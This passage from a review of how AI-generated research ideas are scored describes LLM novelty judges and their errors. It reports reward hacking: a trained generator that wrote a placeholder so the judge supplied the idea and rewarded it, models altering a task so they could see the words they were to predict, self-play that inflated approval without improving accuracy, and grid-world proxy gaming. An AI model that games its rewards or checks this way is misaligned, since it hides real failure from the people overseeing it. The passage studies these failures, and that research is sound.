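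Changing the judge's prompt can also change which idea generator appears better. Judges compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family, with no assumption about which should win. On average, changing the prompt reversed or otherwise changed a quarter to a third of the verdicts. For one judge, it raised the stronger model's share of wins from 38% to 67%.

### Why searching the literature helped little

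Novelty depends on what already exists, but giving judges related papers helped only some of them. In the tests with one human and one machine idea, five related abstracts improved the accuracy of two judges by about 11 points but made no significant difference to the other four. A stronger system, GPT-5.6 Sol with unlimited web searches, judged ideas one at a time. It did worse than Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts and cost ten times as much.

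To find out why, Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten ideas that GPT-5.4 had judged correctly every time without the abstracts and wrongly every time with them. In some cases, the model had correctly called a combination of known parts original, but called the same combination a simple synthesis when given abstracts of separate papers about the parts.

The opposite also happened. GPT-5.4 had rejected some machine ideas as combinations of familiar methods, but it rated them as new when none of the five abstracts covered the whole idea. The prompt asked for novelty relative to the papers provided, which may have encouraged this mistake. The researchers chose these ten cases because the abstracts had made the judgments worse, so the cases do not show how often this happens.

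A judge's scores may also be unaffected by the evidence it is given. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) tested RAG-Novelty, a judge that reads a paper together with a summary of related work. Its scores correlated at 0.69 with reviewers' scores for technical novelty. When they replaced each paper's summary with another paper's, chosen at random, the correlation was 0.68. The judge also failed a test in which the earlier work included an exact copy of the paper.

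Liu and Zhai argue that the judge was responding to the general quality of the title and abstract. Reviewers' novelty scores are also closely tied to quality. The sample contained only papers that reviewers agreed were high or low in novelty, and 93.5% of them were either high in novelty and accepted by the conference or low in novelty and rejected. Among accepted papers alone, the judge's correlation with the reviewers almost disappeared. That result is hard to interpret because removing the rejected papers also removed most of those with low novelty scores.

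The pairs of human ideas in the prompt tests have the same problem. In each pair, the more novel idea came from a highly rated accepted paper and the less novel one from a low-rated rejected paper. A judge that could recognise a good paper would do well on these pairs without assessing novelty.

### Published ideas that judges called new

Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAREWARD*, tested whether judges could recognise already published ideas. They turned 50 papers from 2025 into anonymous proposals without results or distinctive names. Four evaluators rated the proposals' novelty, and a score of at least 0.6 out of 1 counted as calling an idea novel. Three of them could search the literature and had access to the source papers.

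ARIS rated 42% of the published ideas as novel, the lowest share of any evaluator, while Intern-Atlas rated all of them as novel. ARIS found the source paper in 48% of cases, and InnoEval, another system with web search, found it in only 14%. Intern-Atlas found it in 80% of cases but still gave every idea a high novelty score. By contrast, the plagiarism detectors that Gupta and Pruthi tested often missed copied ideas because they failed to find the source.

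A system meant to stop researchers from repeating published work should give a low score to a proposal that repeats its source paper. An evaluator might instead have reasoned that the two were the same piece of work, and that the idea had been original when it appeared.

The test contained no unpublished ideas, so a judge that gave everything a low score would look perfect. ARIS's lower error rate therefore doesn't prove good judgment. In another test by Xin and colleagues, ARIS picked the accepted paper over the rejected one only 50.7% of the time, about the same as guessing.

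### Whether wording alone raises a score

The evidence about framing is indirect, because none of these studies compared scores for the same idea written once plainly and once with confident claims such as "the first" or "a fundamental gap".

Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote every idea to change its presentation while trying to preserve its content. With the standard prompt, accuracy on pairs that included a machine idea changed by between −6.2 and +1.3 points, depending on the judge. This is small compared with the effect of changing the prompt. But they rewrote both ideas in each pair, so the test does not show whether better presentation would help one idea beat the other.

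Exact wording also seems to have little effect on RAG-Novelty's scores. Liu and Zhai report that the quality signal it picked up remained after thorough paraphrasing. Framing could still affect the scores, because a paraphrase can keep a confident claim while changing the words.

Xin and colleagues found that most evaluators were better at judging significance than other aspects of an idea. They suggest that significant ideas are often presented with noticeable language about their contributions, but they did not test this explanation. In their tests of simple features, choosing the proposal that mentioned more baselines (existing methods that a new one has to beat) identified the accepted paper in 57% of pairs, compared with 58% for GPT-5.5. A score of 58% therefore requires little judgment, though this does not show that GPT-5.5 counted baselines.

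Judges also seem to respond to the kind of idea, apart from its wording. The standard prompt in the ICLR tests included an instruction not to reward haphazard combinations of common methods, along with two related warnings. Without all three, all six judges were 5 to 13 points less accurate on pairs with a machine idea, while their accuracy on human pairs hardly changed. The judges apparently gave machine ideas too much credit for combining methods unless instructed not to.

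### Evidence in favour of the judges

Judges do not always prefer machine ideas. Xin and colleagues also asked two experts to choose the better idea in 50 pairs, each with one from a human paper and one from a language model. Four language-model judges matched the experts in 67–81% of pairs. General reward models, trained to score ordinary chatbot answers, matched them in only 8–41%. The researchers interpret very low accuracy on this test as a bias towards machine text, which suggests that the experts favoured the human ideas.

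Several differences could explain why this result doesn't match RQ-Bench's. The judges here read full proposals with methods and planned experiments, and assessed overall quality rather than non-obviousness. They compared one human idea with one machine idea instead of the best of five. Small models wrote some of the machine ideas, and those ideas may have been easier to beat.

Training a judge on preferences can improve it further. Both Bao and colleagues and Xin and colleagues trained models to give each idea a single score, r, so that differences in score predict which of two ideas people prefer:

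P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted chance is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A scores one point more than B. Training raises the score of the preferred idea in each pair and lowers the other's score.

Bao and colleagues trained their model on the scientists' ratings. On new pairs, it picked the hypothesis the scientist considered more novel 69% of the time in biology and 64% in the social sciences. Standard judges that scored each hypothesis separately were close to chance. When these judges compared two hypotheses directly, they reached 53–61%, but their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its logic.

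### Quality or authorship

A trained judge could do well by recognising whether a human or a machine wrote an idea. This is a serious possibility for IdeaReward, the model that Xin and colleagues trained. Its 19,670 training pairs came mainly from conference decisions and citation counts, but 826 simply treated a human idea as better than a machine one. The table compares two versions of IdeaReward with the four untrained judges.

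| Choice between | IdeaReward | Untrained judges |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and rejected human papers | 67–68% | 58–63% |
| More-cited and less-cited human papers | 70–72% | 57–59% |
| Human and machine ideas | 98–100% | 67–81% |
| Two machine ideas | 91–94% | 76–91% |

The near-perfect result for human and machine ideas could come largely from recognising who wrote each idea. To check, the researchers built 60 pairs in which a machine idea was better than a weak human one. A judge that always preferred human ideas would get every pair wrong. The two versions of IdeaReward got 72% and 77% right, so they had learned more than how to recognise who wrote an idea. They were still much less accurate than on the original pairs, perhaps because they somewhat favoured human ideas or because the new pairs were harder.

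IdeaReward's choices between two human papers are better evidence that it learned something about quality, because it cannot make those choices by recognising human authorship. It beats the untrained judges on these pairs by a modest margin. Its choices between two machine ideas are less informative. In some training pairs the stronger model's idea counted as the better one, so IdeaReward may have learned to recognise the stronger model's writing.

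In a more practical test, IdeaReward and other judges each chose the best of seven ideas on 60 topics. One language model had written all seven ideas for a topic, so the judges could not use authorship as a clue. Experts preferred IdeaReward's choice to GPT-5.5's in 63% of the comparisons that were not ties, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experts judged only the proposals, so the result does not show which ideas would have worked. In the Stanford studies, experts' scores for proposals barely predicted their scores for the finished projects.

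The model trained on scientists' ratings could not have relied on human authorship either, because a language model wrote every hypothesis they rated. It seems to have learned more than a preference for polished writing. When Bao and colleagues trained versions on novelty alone, those versions predicted the scientists' feasibility ratings less than half the time. A preference for polished writing should have helped predict both ratings, unless the scientists valued polish in only one. However, the scientists gave lower novelty ratings to hypotheses that resembled their own, so the model may partly have learned which ideas those scientists had already considered.

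## Training an idea generator on a judge's score

The judges in those tests scored ideas that nobody had optimised for a high score. Training tests a judge much harder, because the generator writes thousands of ideas and whatever scores well becomes more common. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to propose research ideas this way, and at one point the model learned to get almost the full reward without proposing anything.

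### Rewarding a match with a published paper

Salimi and colleagues rewarded their generator for arriving at an idea that a good paper had already proposed. They wanted novel ideas, but they thought a language-model judge would recognise similarity more reliably than novelty. They took highly rated papers from two machine-learning conferences, ICLR 2024 and NeurIPS 2025, and had other models turn each paper into a research question that left out the paper's solution. The papers appeared after the generator's training data ended, so it could not recall them.

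The generator was a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, and the full training set had 2,476 questions. Training repeats four steps:

1. The generator reads a question and writes eight ideas.
2. The judge, which runs on a larger model called GPT-OSS 120B, compares each idea with the abstract of the original paper. The generator never sees the abstract.
3. The judge gives an idea 1 if it shares the paper's core method and 0 if it doesn't.
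4. Training makes an idea more likely if its reward is above the average for the eight, and less likely if it is below.

If one idea out of eight earns a 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.125. That idea then gets a push of +0.875, and the other seven get −0.125 each. If all eight earn the same reward, the question has no effect on training. This method is a version of *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. Salimi and colleagues adjusted it so that long answers had no more influence than short ones. They left out a common safeguard in this kind of training, which is to penalise the generator for moving away from its original behaviour.

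Under this reward, an open question has only one correct answer. Matching a highly rated paper is some evidence that an idea is sound, but a better idea that uses a different method gets no reward. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may favour proposals that resemble well-known work.

### The placeholder exploit

The generator raised its score by writing very long ideas, adding specific details unrelated to the question, or writing ideas vague enough to fit many papers.

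In one exploit, the generator wrote a placeholder such as "... the answer part ..." instead of an idea. The judge, which had the question and the paper's abstract, treated the placeholder as a gap to fill. It wrote the missing idea in its own reasoning, found that this idea closely matched the abstract, and gave a reward of 1. Like Eurisko's rule H59, the generator received credit for work done elsewhere in the system, but unlike H59, it didn't alter any record.

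The average reward stayed near zero for the first six passes through the training questions, then rose sharply and was close to 1 by the eleventh. From this curve alone, training would have looked like a sudden success. Salimi and colleagues discovered the problem by reading outputs that had earned a 1.

The exploit may have been easy to find. The published prompt contains a template with a bracketed instruction where the idea should go, and a placeholder is nearly a copy of that template. A placeholder also works for every question, while a genuine match requires a different idea each time. Once all eight answers to a question are placeholders that score 1, none is above average, so training does not move the generator away from them.

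The exploit works only if the judge can write the answer itself and has the answer available while it writes, so a program that checks a number against an answer key could not make this mistake.

### Repairing the judge

Salimi and colleagues tried more than 50 prompting strategies for the judge and compared them on 177 cases from several training runs, including some exploits. Each case contained a question, an abstract and a generated idea, and seven experts decided by majority vote whether the idea matched the abstract. The table gives results for the best version of each type of judge, averaged over five runs. *Precision* is the share of rewarded ideas that the experts considered matches, and *recall* is the share of the experts' matches that the judge rewarded.

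| Type of judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one yes-or-no question | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Numerical text similarity | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Checklist of the paper's methods | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Overlap of technical keywords | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Simulated conference review of novelty | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

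The final judge uses three copies of the same model. Two "analysts" break the paper's method into components, compare them with the idea and respond to each other. An "evaluator" then reads the discussion and decides. The analysts are also instructed not to invent an idea if they receive only a placeholder.

This judge is less accurate overall than the single yes-or-no question because it misses 70% of the ideas that experts considered matches. Salimi and colleagues chose it anyway, arguing that failing to reward a good idea does less harm than rewarding an exploit, which training would then spread.

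Missed ideas still harm training. If the judge overlooks an idea that matches the paper and gives another of the eight a 1, the overlooked idea gets the same push of −0.125 as nonsense would, so training makes a good idea less likely. If two of the eight match and the judge has an independent 30% chance of recognising each, it misses both 49% of the time, and the generator learns nothing from having found them.

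Random misses by the judge would mainly slow training, but systematic ones could distort it. For example, if the judge tends to overlook matches that use unfamiliar terms, the generator will learn to use familiar ones. Salimi and colleagues do not report which kinds of matches the judge missed.

The perfect precision is also based on few cases. Since the final judge's only errors were missed matches, its accuracy and recall imply that about 56 of the 177 ideas were matches and that it rewarded about 17 of them per run. A judge whose rewards were right only 84% of the time would get 17 out of 17 about once in twenty tests. Adding a third analyst lowered precision to 0.96 and adding a fourth restored it to 1.00, a difference of only about one case per run. The researchers also chose among their many designs using the same 177 cases, which favours a design that happens to suit those cases.

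Precision also depends on what share of the ideas are good. Suppose only 2% of a generator's ideas match their papers, and the judge rewards 30% of the matches and 1% of the non-matches. Out of 10,000 ideas, it would reward 60 matches and 98 non-matches, so its precision would be 38%. A judge that rewards 1% of non-matches would still have about a 30% chance of rewarding none of the roughly 121 in the test set.

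Most importantly, the 177 cases came from earlier generators that had exploited earlier judges. Training a generator against the new judge will favor outputs that exploit the new judge's mistakes. Testing on the 177 cases shows that the repair works against known exploits, but finding new ones requires inspecting outputs from later training.

### Higher novelty, lower feasibility

Salimi and colleagues compared the trained generator with its untrained version and several other idea-generating systems. They also repeated the training with a smaller, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A different language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, compared the systems' ideas in pairs, and the researchers converted the results to a scale from 1 (worst possible) to 5 (best possible). The table shows the 7B results for three sets of questions, the third of which came from papers written by the AI Scientist, an automated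 research system.

| Source of questions | Novelty, untrained | Novelty, trained | Feasibility, untrained | Feasibility, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 2.15 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.98 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 1.93 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.05 |
| AI Scientist papers | 1.93 | 5.00 | 3.89 | 1.39 |

The trained model also scored 5.00 for expected effectiveness on all three sets. Rankings like these can make small differences look large. When the same judge rated each idea separately from 1 to 5, the trained model scored 4.10 for feasibility on the ICLR questions and the untrained model scored 4.12.

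The selection method also contributed to the novelty scores. For each question, the trained model wrote ten ideas and selected one as the most novel, while the untrained model had no such step. Selection doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the 14B model ranked high for novelty and low for feasibility on the ICLR questions even without it.

The training reward is one likely reason for the low feasibility. The judge ignores the planned data and evaluation when it checks whether an idea shares the paper's method, so an idea can earn full reward without a practical way to test it.

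Human experts saw a milder trade-off. On 30 open questions from doctoral students, they rated the trained 14B model's ideas higher than the untrained model's for novelty (3.43 versus 2.83 out of 5) but slightly lower for feasibility (3.13 versus 3.29). They also expected the trained model's ideas to be more effective (3.38 versus 2.93). The model therefore seems to have learned something readers value from the repaired reward. But these experts, like the first reviewers in the Stanford studies, rated only proposals.

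### Experiments as the reward

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), a team that includes all three researchers behind the Stanford studies, replaced the judge with experiments. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, one language model proposes an idea, another turns it into code, and a cluster of processors runs the code and returns a score.

They used two tasks. In the first, ideas had to improve a GRPO program that trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, and the score was the trained model's accuracy. In the second, ideas had to speed up the training of a small language model. Each of these training runs lasted 25 minutes, and the reward was 1 divided by the model's final prediction error. An idea that failed to run earned 0 in either task.

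The researchers first tried an evolutionary search, which leaves the idea generator's weights unchanged. In each round, the generator received earlier ideas with their scores and proposed variations on the successful ones as well as new ideas. Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best entry from students in a Stanford course. On the speed task, it cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

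The mathematics result came from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which found in the second round that a simpler training rule worked better and then tuned that rule's settings. Of the three models tested, only Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas as the search continued.

Si and colleagues then used the same scores to train a generator, Qwen3-30B, with GRPO. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 in mathematics and from 0.194 to 0.246 in the speed task, but the best idea in each round did not improve.

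Training narrowed the range of ideas. At the start of the speed task, 51 of 128 ideas proposed either swapping one standard method of rescaling the network's internal values for another or averaging the model's weights over time. By the end, 119 of 128 proposed one of these two simple changes.

The average reward can rise because more ideas run successfully, even if the ideas are no better. In the speed task, an idea that runs but only matches the original program earns about 0.31. If every successful idea earned that much, raising the success rate from 63% to 80% would account for the whole improvement from 0.194 to 0.246. Simple ideas are easier to turn into working code, so the reward favours them.

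The generator also spent less time reasoning before it answered. Early in training, ideas that followed longer reasoning were more likely to fail to run. Si and colleagues think longer reasoning led to more complicated ideas, which meant shorter reasoning earned more reward.

The generator degenerated into repeating two safe suggestions, even though its ideas ran and the scores were correct. Its training made this easy because each task used a single prompt, so the same idea could earn a reward every time. Salimi and colleagues' generator had a different target for each question, which made repetition less useful until it found a placeholder that worked for all of them.

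Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the mathematics task: showing the generator earlier results, rewarding longer output, and penalising similarity to the previous round's ideas. The length reward stopped the reasoning from getting shorter but did not improve the total reward. The similarity penalty kept the ideas varied but did not improve the scores much. The researchers ended all three trials early, so longer runs might have given different results.

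Experiments do not rule out gaming either. During development, models repeatedly changed the small language model so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict. The researchers responded by making it predict one word, or part of a word, at a time. They also put the scoring code for the mathematics task where the generated programs could not change it. They did not check whether the best ideas would work on larger models or other data.

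### A judge that marks its own answers

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) directly tested what happens when a model trains on a judge's approval. It used school mathematics rather than research ideas because known correct answers made it possible to measure how far the judge's verdicts drifted from the truth.

Zhou trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters by *self-play*, in which the model wrote four answers to each question and then judged them itself without seeing the correct answer. Training made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. After two rounds, the judge's approval rate on 1,319 new questions had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

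Accuracy was this low because Zhou had deliberately prevented the model from reasoning at length. This matters for the size of the effect. The gap between approval and accuracy is

gap = (1 − A) × F − A × M

where A is the share of correct answers, F is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and M is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Since F cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − A. A generator that is right 20% of the time can produce a gap of up to 80 points, while one that is right 84% of the time can produce at most 16. When Zhou allowed full reasoning on a related set of problems, accuracy was about 84% and the gap was 9 points.

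Other judges accepted many of the same wrong answers. The table shows the share that each judge accepted after training. The last two rows come from a sample of 128 questions.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 91% |
| A larger Qwen model (14 billion parameters) | 77% |
| Three models from different developers, all of which must accept | 55% |
| The model itself, told to recompute the answer | 72% |
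| The model itself, after writing down its own answer | 1.2% |

When the three-model panel's approval was used as the training reward, the generator learned to satisfy all three models at once, and the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, approval did not inflate and accuracy rose by about 3 points, which suggests that training on the panel's approval caused the inflation.

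When the model Gemma was both the idea generator and the judge, approval became inflated in only three of five training runs.

Having the judge write its own answer first worked because it then accepted only answers that agreed with its own. In Salimi and colleagues' system, the judge also produced its own answer, but this caused the exploit. The judge compared its answer with the abstract and ignored the fact that the generator's idea was missing.

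Zhou's repair works only when the judge can solve the problem and a program can check the answer by exact match, and usually neither is true for research ideas. The experiment is strong evidence that this kind of training can make errors more convincing, but the effect may be much larger or smaller for research ideas.

Yang and Shi ran an experiment closer to research, in which claims written to score well with a judge were less often true. A second judge from another developer also rated those claims more novel in all six comparisons, but lower in quality. This suggests that different judges can share a mistaken preference for claims that sound novel, although a separate quality score may provide some warning.

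### Authors and reviewers adapting to each other

In all these experiments, the judge stayed fixed while the generator adapted to it, but in science, reviewers adapt too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model this mathematically in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, using numbers they chose to illustrate a mechanism, not estimates from any conference.

Authors in the model choose between work designed to get accepted and exploratory work. Reviewers choose between careful checking and quick judgments based on superficial signs of quality. People or machines can fill either role. Let x be the share of authors who aim for acceptance and y the share of reviews that are quick. In the main example, the advantage of each shortcut is

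for authors: −0.1 + 0.4y

for reviewers: −0.2 + 0.4x

The formula follows from assumed costs and acceptance rates. Careful reviewers accept 45% of acceptance-oriented papers and 65% of exploratory ones, and quick reviewers do the reverse. An accepted paper is worth 1 to its author, and producing one costs 0.1 if it is acceptance-oriented and 0.2 if it is exploratory, whether or not it is accepted. With only careful reviewers, the acceptance-oriented author expects 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 and the exploratory author 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45, a difference of −0.1. Quick judgments become more attractive to reviewers as acceptance-oriented papers add to their workload.

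Authors start to prefer aiming for acceptance over exploratory work when more than 25% of reviews are quick, and reviewers start to prefer quick reviews when more than half of authors aim for acceptance. If both shares are below these thresholds, careful reviewing and exploratory work support each other. If both are above, quick reviewing and aiming for acceptance spread until everyone does them. If only one is above, the outcome depends on the starting shares and on how quickly each group adjusts.

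Both outcomes are stable, and 65% of papers are accepted in each. If an exploratory paper is worth 1 unit to science and an acceptance-oriented paper 0.6, the scientific value per submission is 0.65 in the careful outcome and 0.39 in the shortcut outcome. A count of publications would not reveal this loss. The loss depends on the assumed value of 0.6. If acceptance-oriented papers were worth 1.2 units, the shortcut outcome would be better, at 0.78, although everyone in the model would behave as before.

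The cycle also depends on authors and reviewers each making the other's shortcut more attractive. When Liu and colleagues removed the effect of authors on reviewers, both starting points they tested led to careful reviewing. When they doubled the number of papers that acceptance-oriented authors could produce, both starting points led to the shortcut outcome, because low-effort production was then worthwhile even with careful reviewers.

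Once the shortcuts dominate, small reforms may fail because neither group gains by changing first. In the main example, either of two permanent policies can restore careful reviewing on its own. One is having outside experts carefully review more than 75% of submissions, and the other is paying careful reviewers more than 0.2. A temporary payment can also work if it lasts until careful reviewing and exploratory work can sustain each other. The 75% figure comes from the model's formula, in which exploratory work has the higher payoff only when quick reviews decide fewer than 25% of submissions. Different assumptions about costs or acceptance rates would change it.

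## What the cases share and where they differ

Each score below was meant to guide a program or a group of people towards something worthwhile, but could be high even when they had not reached it.

| Score | Who or what computes it | What raised it without adding value | Repair | What the repair left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of a rule in Eurisko | Eurisko's own editable code | H59 added its name to other rules' discoveries | Code that the rules could not change | Credit for trivial steps and repeated conjectures |
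| Prediction error | The agent's model of its surroundings | Random pictures on a screen | Subtract the expected noise, or reward learning progress | Poor noise estimates; learnable trivia |
| Learning progress | The agent's record of its errors or successes | Endless variations on a known task | OMNI's language model marks tasks as boring | Mistaken labels, as with synonyms |
| Distance from earlier behaviour | A formula over features the designer picks | Wandering into empty space | Outer walls, or a minimal criterion | The designer must know which differences matter |
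| Change of belief in AutoDiscovery | A language model's answers before and after an analysis | Repeats of one finding; chance patterns | Show the model related earlier findings | Chance findings; the loss of useful repeat tests |
| Rating of a written proposal | Expert reviewers | Ideas that looked better on paper than in practice | Carry out the idea and rate it again | About 100 hours of work per idea |
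| Novelty rating of an idea | A prompted language model | Narrow questions; a change of prompt | Train the judge on experts' choices | Modest agreement; possible bias towards human authors |
| Match with a published paper | A language model that has the paper's abstract | A placeholder instead of an idea | Two analysts and an evaluator | No reward for 70% of true matches |
| Experimental result | A program that runs the idea | Two simple ideas, repeated | Penalise similarity to earlier ideas | Little improvement in the results |

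### Gaming, degeneration and measurement error

H59 and the placeholder are clear cases of gaming. H59 changed the record of who had discovered what, and the placeholder led the judge to write the missing idea. Another clear case is the model that earned a larger diversity bonus by writing extremely long answers to mathematics problems.

The agent at the television, the robots in open space and the generator that repeated two simple ideas all degenerated even though their scores were correct. The television's pictures were unpredictable, the robots' stopping places were new, and the generator's ideas ran successfully.

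Most of the other failures are measurement errors, in which an idea gets the wrong score without anyone exploiting the scoring. The first Stanford reviewers overrated many machine ideas, and some judges reversed their verdicts when the prompt changed. AutoDiscovery has a measurement error when it mistakes a chance pattern for a real effect, and it degenerates when it rewards the same surprise twice. The second problem arises because the original formula starts every test from the model's initial beliefs.

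Extra measurements can reduce random errors, but they don't help with degeneration. For example, ten accurate measurements of prediction error at the television would all be high.

### Optimisation pressure or a flawed judge

A wrong score shows that a judge is flawed, but to show that optimisation made the problem worse, an experiment has to compare the score with an independent measure before and after optimisation. Zhou's self-play experiment and Yang and Shi's test of rewritten instructions both did this. The judges' scores rose in both, while accuracy stayed about level in Zhou's experiment and fell sharply in Yang and Shi's. Salimi and colleagues did not continuously check scores against an independent measure, but the placeholders they found among the rewarded outputs leave little doubt that optimisation made the problem worse there too.

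The television experiments also show optimisation pressure, because training steered agents towards the noise. Sinhahajari and colleagues and Bao and colleagues compared judges with experts, but did not train anything to please the judges. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for automated peer reviewers, did the same. One system it tested, SEA, called the work novel in 83% of its claims about novelty, compared with 62% for human reviews. Another, DeepReview, did so in only 41%, so not all of these systems tend to praise novelty.

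AutoDiscovery and the first Stanford study fall in between. AutoDiscovery searches for surprises but does not retrain the model that proposes hypotheses. The Stanford system used a language-model ranker to select its best proposals, but it did not optimize that selection for the ratings experts later gave them.

Some judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) tested a novelty scorer on 98 ideas from the first Stanford study. The correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.36–0.43 under three of four ways of combining its scores. The paper compares this with an earlier project, Agentic Reviewer, in which a language model's scores correlated with people's at 0.42 and people's scores correlated with each other at 0.41. These results are encouraging for judges used as filters, but they don't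 show how well the agreement would hold up if a generator were trained on the judge's score.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) separates a model's initial failures from the effects of training. It uses small text-based grid worlds in which the model is given one reward while a hidden reward measures what the designers want. In a world with a hazardous shortcut, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden one before any training in that world. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models on the visible reward in several of these worlds. The visible reward rose, but the hidden reward did not improve and sometimes fell. Çağatan and Zhao think the models were competent enough to find a high-reward strategy quickly, so they settled on it before trying the safe one.

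Part of the initial gap may exist because the prompts didn't tell the models the goal. In a world where the agent should complete laps of a track, one model's hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0 when it was told this goal. A related model that reasons at length reached 48.4 without being told. None of these worlds used a curiosity reward, so the results are only general evidence about optimising proxies.

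### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

The four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant describe often occur together.

*Regressional* effects arise because a proxy is the goal plus some noise, so anyone who picks the highest score picks partly for high noise. This happens with every inexact measure. Chance findings in AutoDiscovery are a good example, because a search for results that contradict the model's expectations favours both real discoveries and samples that contradict those expectations by chance.

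*Extremal* effects occur when a relationship that holds for ordinary scores breaks down at high ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. In their simplest model, the goal equals M + x when the proxy M is at most a, and M + y when M is higher. If a is 5, x is 0 and y is −10, raising the proxy from 4 to 6 lowers the goal from 4 to −4. Prediction error is somewhat similar. It was a useful guide in many games, where progress brings new sights, but its highest values came from the television.

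*Causal* effects arise when acting on the proxy changes its connection to the goal. Suppose that students' scores on two tests are correlated, partly because some students are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, scores on one test will predict scores on the other less well. The closest match is the set of instructions that Yang and Shi's model wrote to raise a judge's score. The instructions banned claims that would seem obvious to experts, but a claim often seems obvious because it is true. The case is also partly adversarial, because the model revised the instructions in response to the judge.

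*Adversarial* effects need a second agent with different goals. In the model by Liu and colleagues, authors are such agents because they want acceptance and respond to what reviewers reward. So are the people who bred cobras. Manheim and Garrabrant say the breeders changed something that affects the proxy and that the authorities had treated as fixed. An agent with a remote control does the same when it changes the channel, so the switchable television resembles the cobra story more than the always-noisy one does.

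H59 is harder to classify. In this scheme, the effect is causal if someone alters their own measure and adversarial if a subordinate alters it. H59 was part of the program that kept the score and had no goals of its own, so neither label fits well.

Some failures may not be Goodhart effects. For the machine-generated ideas in the Stanford follow-up, novelty ratings given before the ideas were carried out barely predicted those given afterwards, so there may have been no relationship for optimisation to break. The generator that repeated two simple ideas has a different problem, because its training raised the average experimental score while its designers also wanted better top ideas.

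*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that the original law doesn't seem to have been about regressional effects. The first objection is partly right here. Calling both the placeholder and the authors' behaviour adversarial doesn't help much in stopping them, because the placeholder calls for a better judge and the authors' behaviour calls for different incentives. The distinction between regressional and extremal effects is more useful, because they differ in what happens when a designer selects harder.

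### Selecting the best of many ideas

Suppose a judge's score for an idea is its value plus its *framing*, meaning everything in the score unrelated to value. The two are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for value and 2 for framing. Their variances add up to 1² + 2² = 5, so the score has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.236.

The best of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.539 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning idea has an expected score of 1.539 × 2.236 = 3.44. Value supplies one fifth of the variance and therefore one fifth of the expected score, or 0.69.

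| Number of ideas | Winner's expected score | Its value | Its framing | Value if the judge saw only value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 | 3.24 |

Selecting with this poor judge is still better than picking at random, and value keeps rising as the number of ideas grows, but much more slowly than the score. Going from 10 ideas to 100 adds 2.17 to the score and only 0.43 to the value.

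Improving the judge can help about as much as generating many more ideas. If the standard deviation of framing falls from 2 to 1, the top-scored of ten ideas has an expected value of 1.09, almost as high as the top-scored of 100 with the original judge. Averaging four judges' scores would achieve this reduction if their errors were independent, but would not help if all four shared the same bias toward claims that sound new.

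In this model, stricter selection never lowers the expected value. But when Yu, Wu and Block had a reward model choose among more and more answers, accuracy rose and then fell. Independent normal noise cannot explain that. The fall could happen if very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, or if the reward model judges the most unusual answers especially inaccurately.

### Putting effort into framing

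The ideas in that calculation exist before the judge sees them. A generator in training can also change what it produces. Suppose it has ten units of effort, and each unit adds either 1 to value or 2 to framing:

score = e_value + 2 × e_framing, with e_value + e_framing = 10

Putting everything into value gives a score of 10 and a value of 10. An even split gives a score of 15 and a value of 5. The highest score, 20, comes from putting everything into framing, which leaves a value of 0. More optimisation reduces value here, whereas more selection in the previous example slowly increased it.

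A partial repair may achieve nothing here. If a stricter judge cuts the return on framing from 2 to 1.1, the generator still scores highest by putting all its effort into framing. The score drops to 11, which might look like progress against inflated scores, but the value is still 0. Once the return falls below 1, all the effort moves to value. A cap on the points from framing shifts effort more gradually. With a return of 2 and a cap of 8 points, the generator puts four units of effort into framing and six into value.

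A judge can also avoid rewarding framing by rewarding almost nothing, but this leaves a generator with very little to learn from. When Salimi and colleagues removed the evaluator from a four-role version of their judge, every reward it gave was correct, but it recognised only 3.3% of the true matches.

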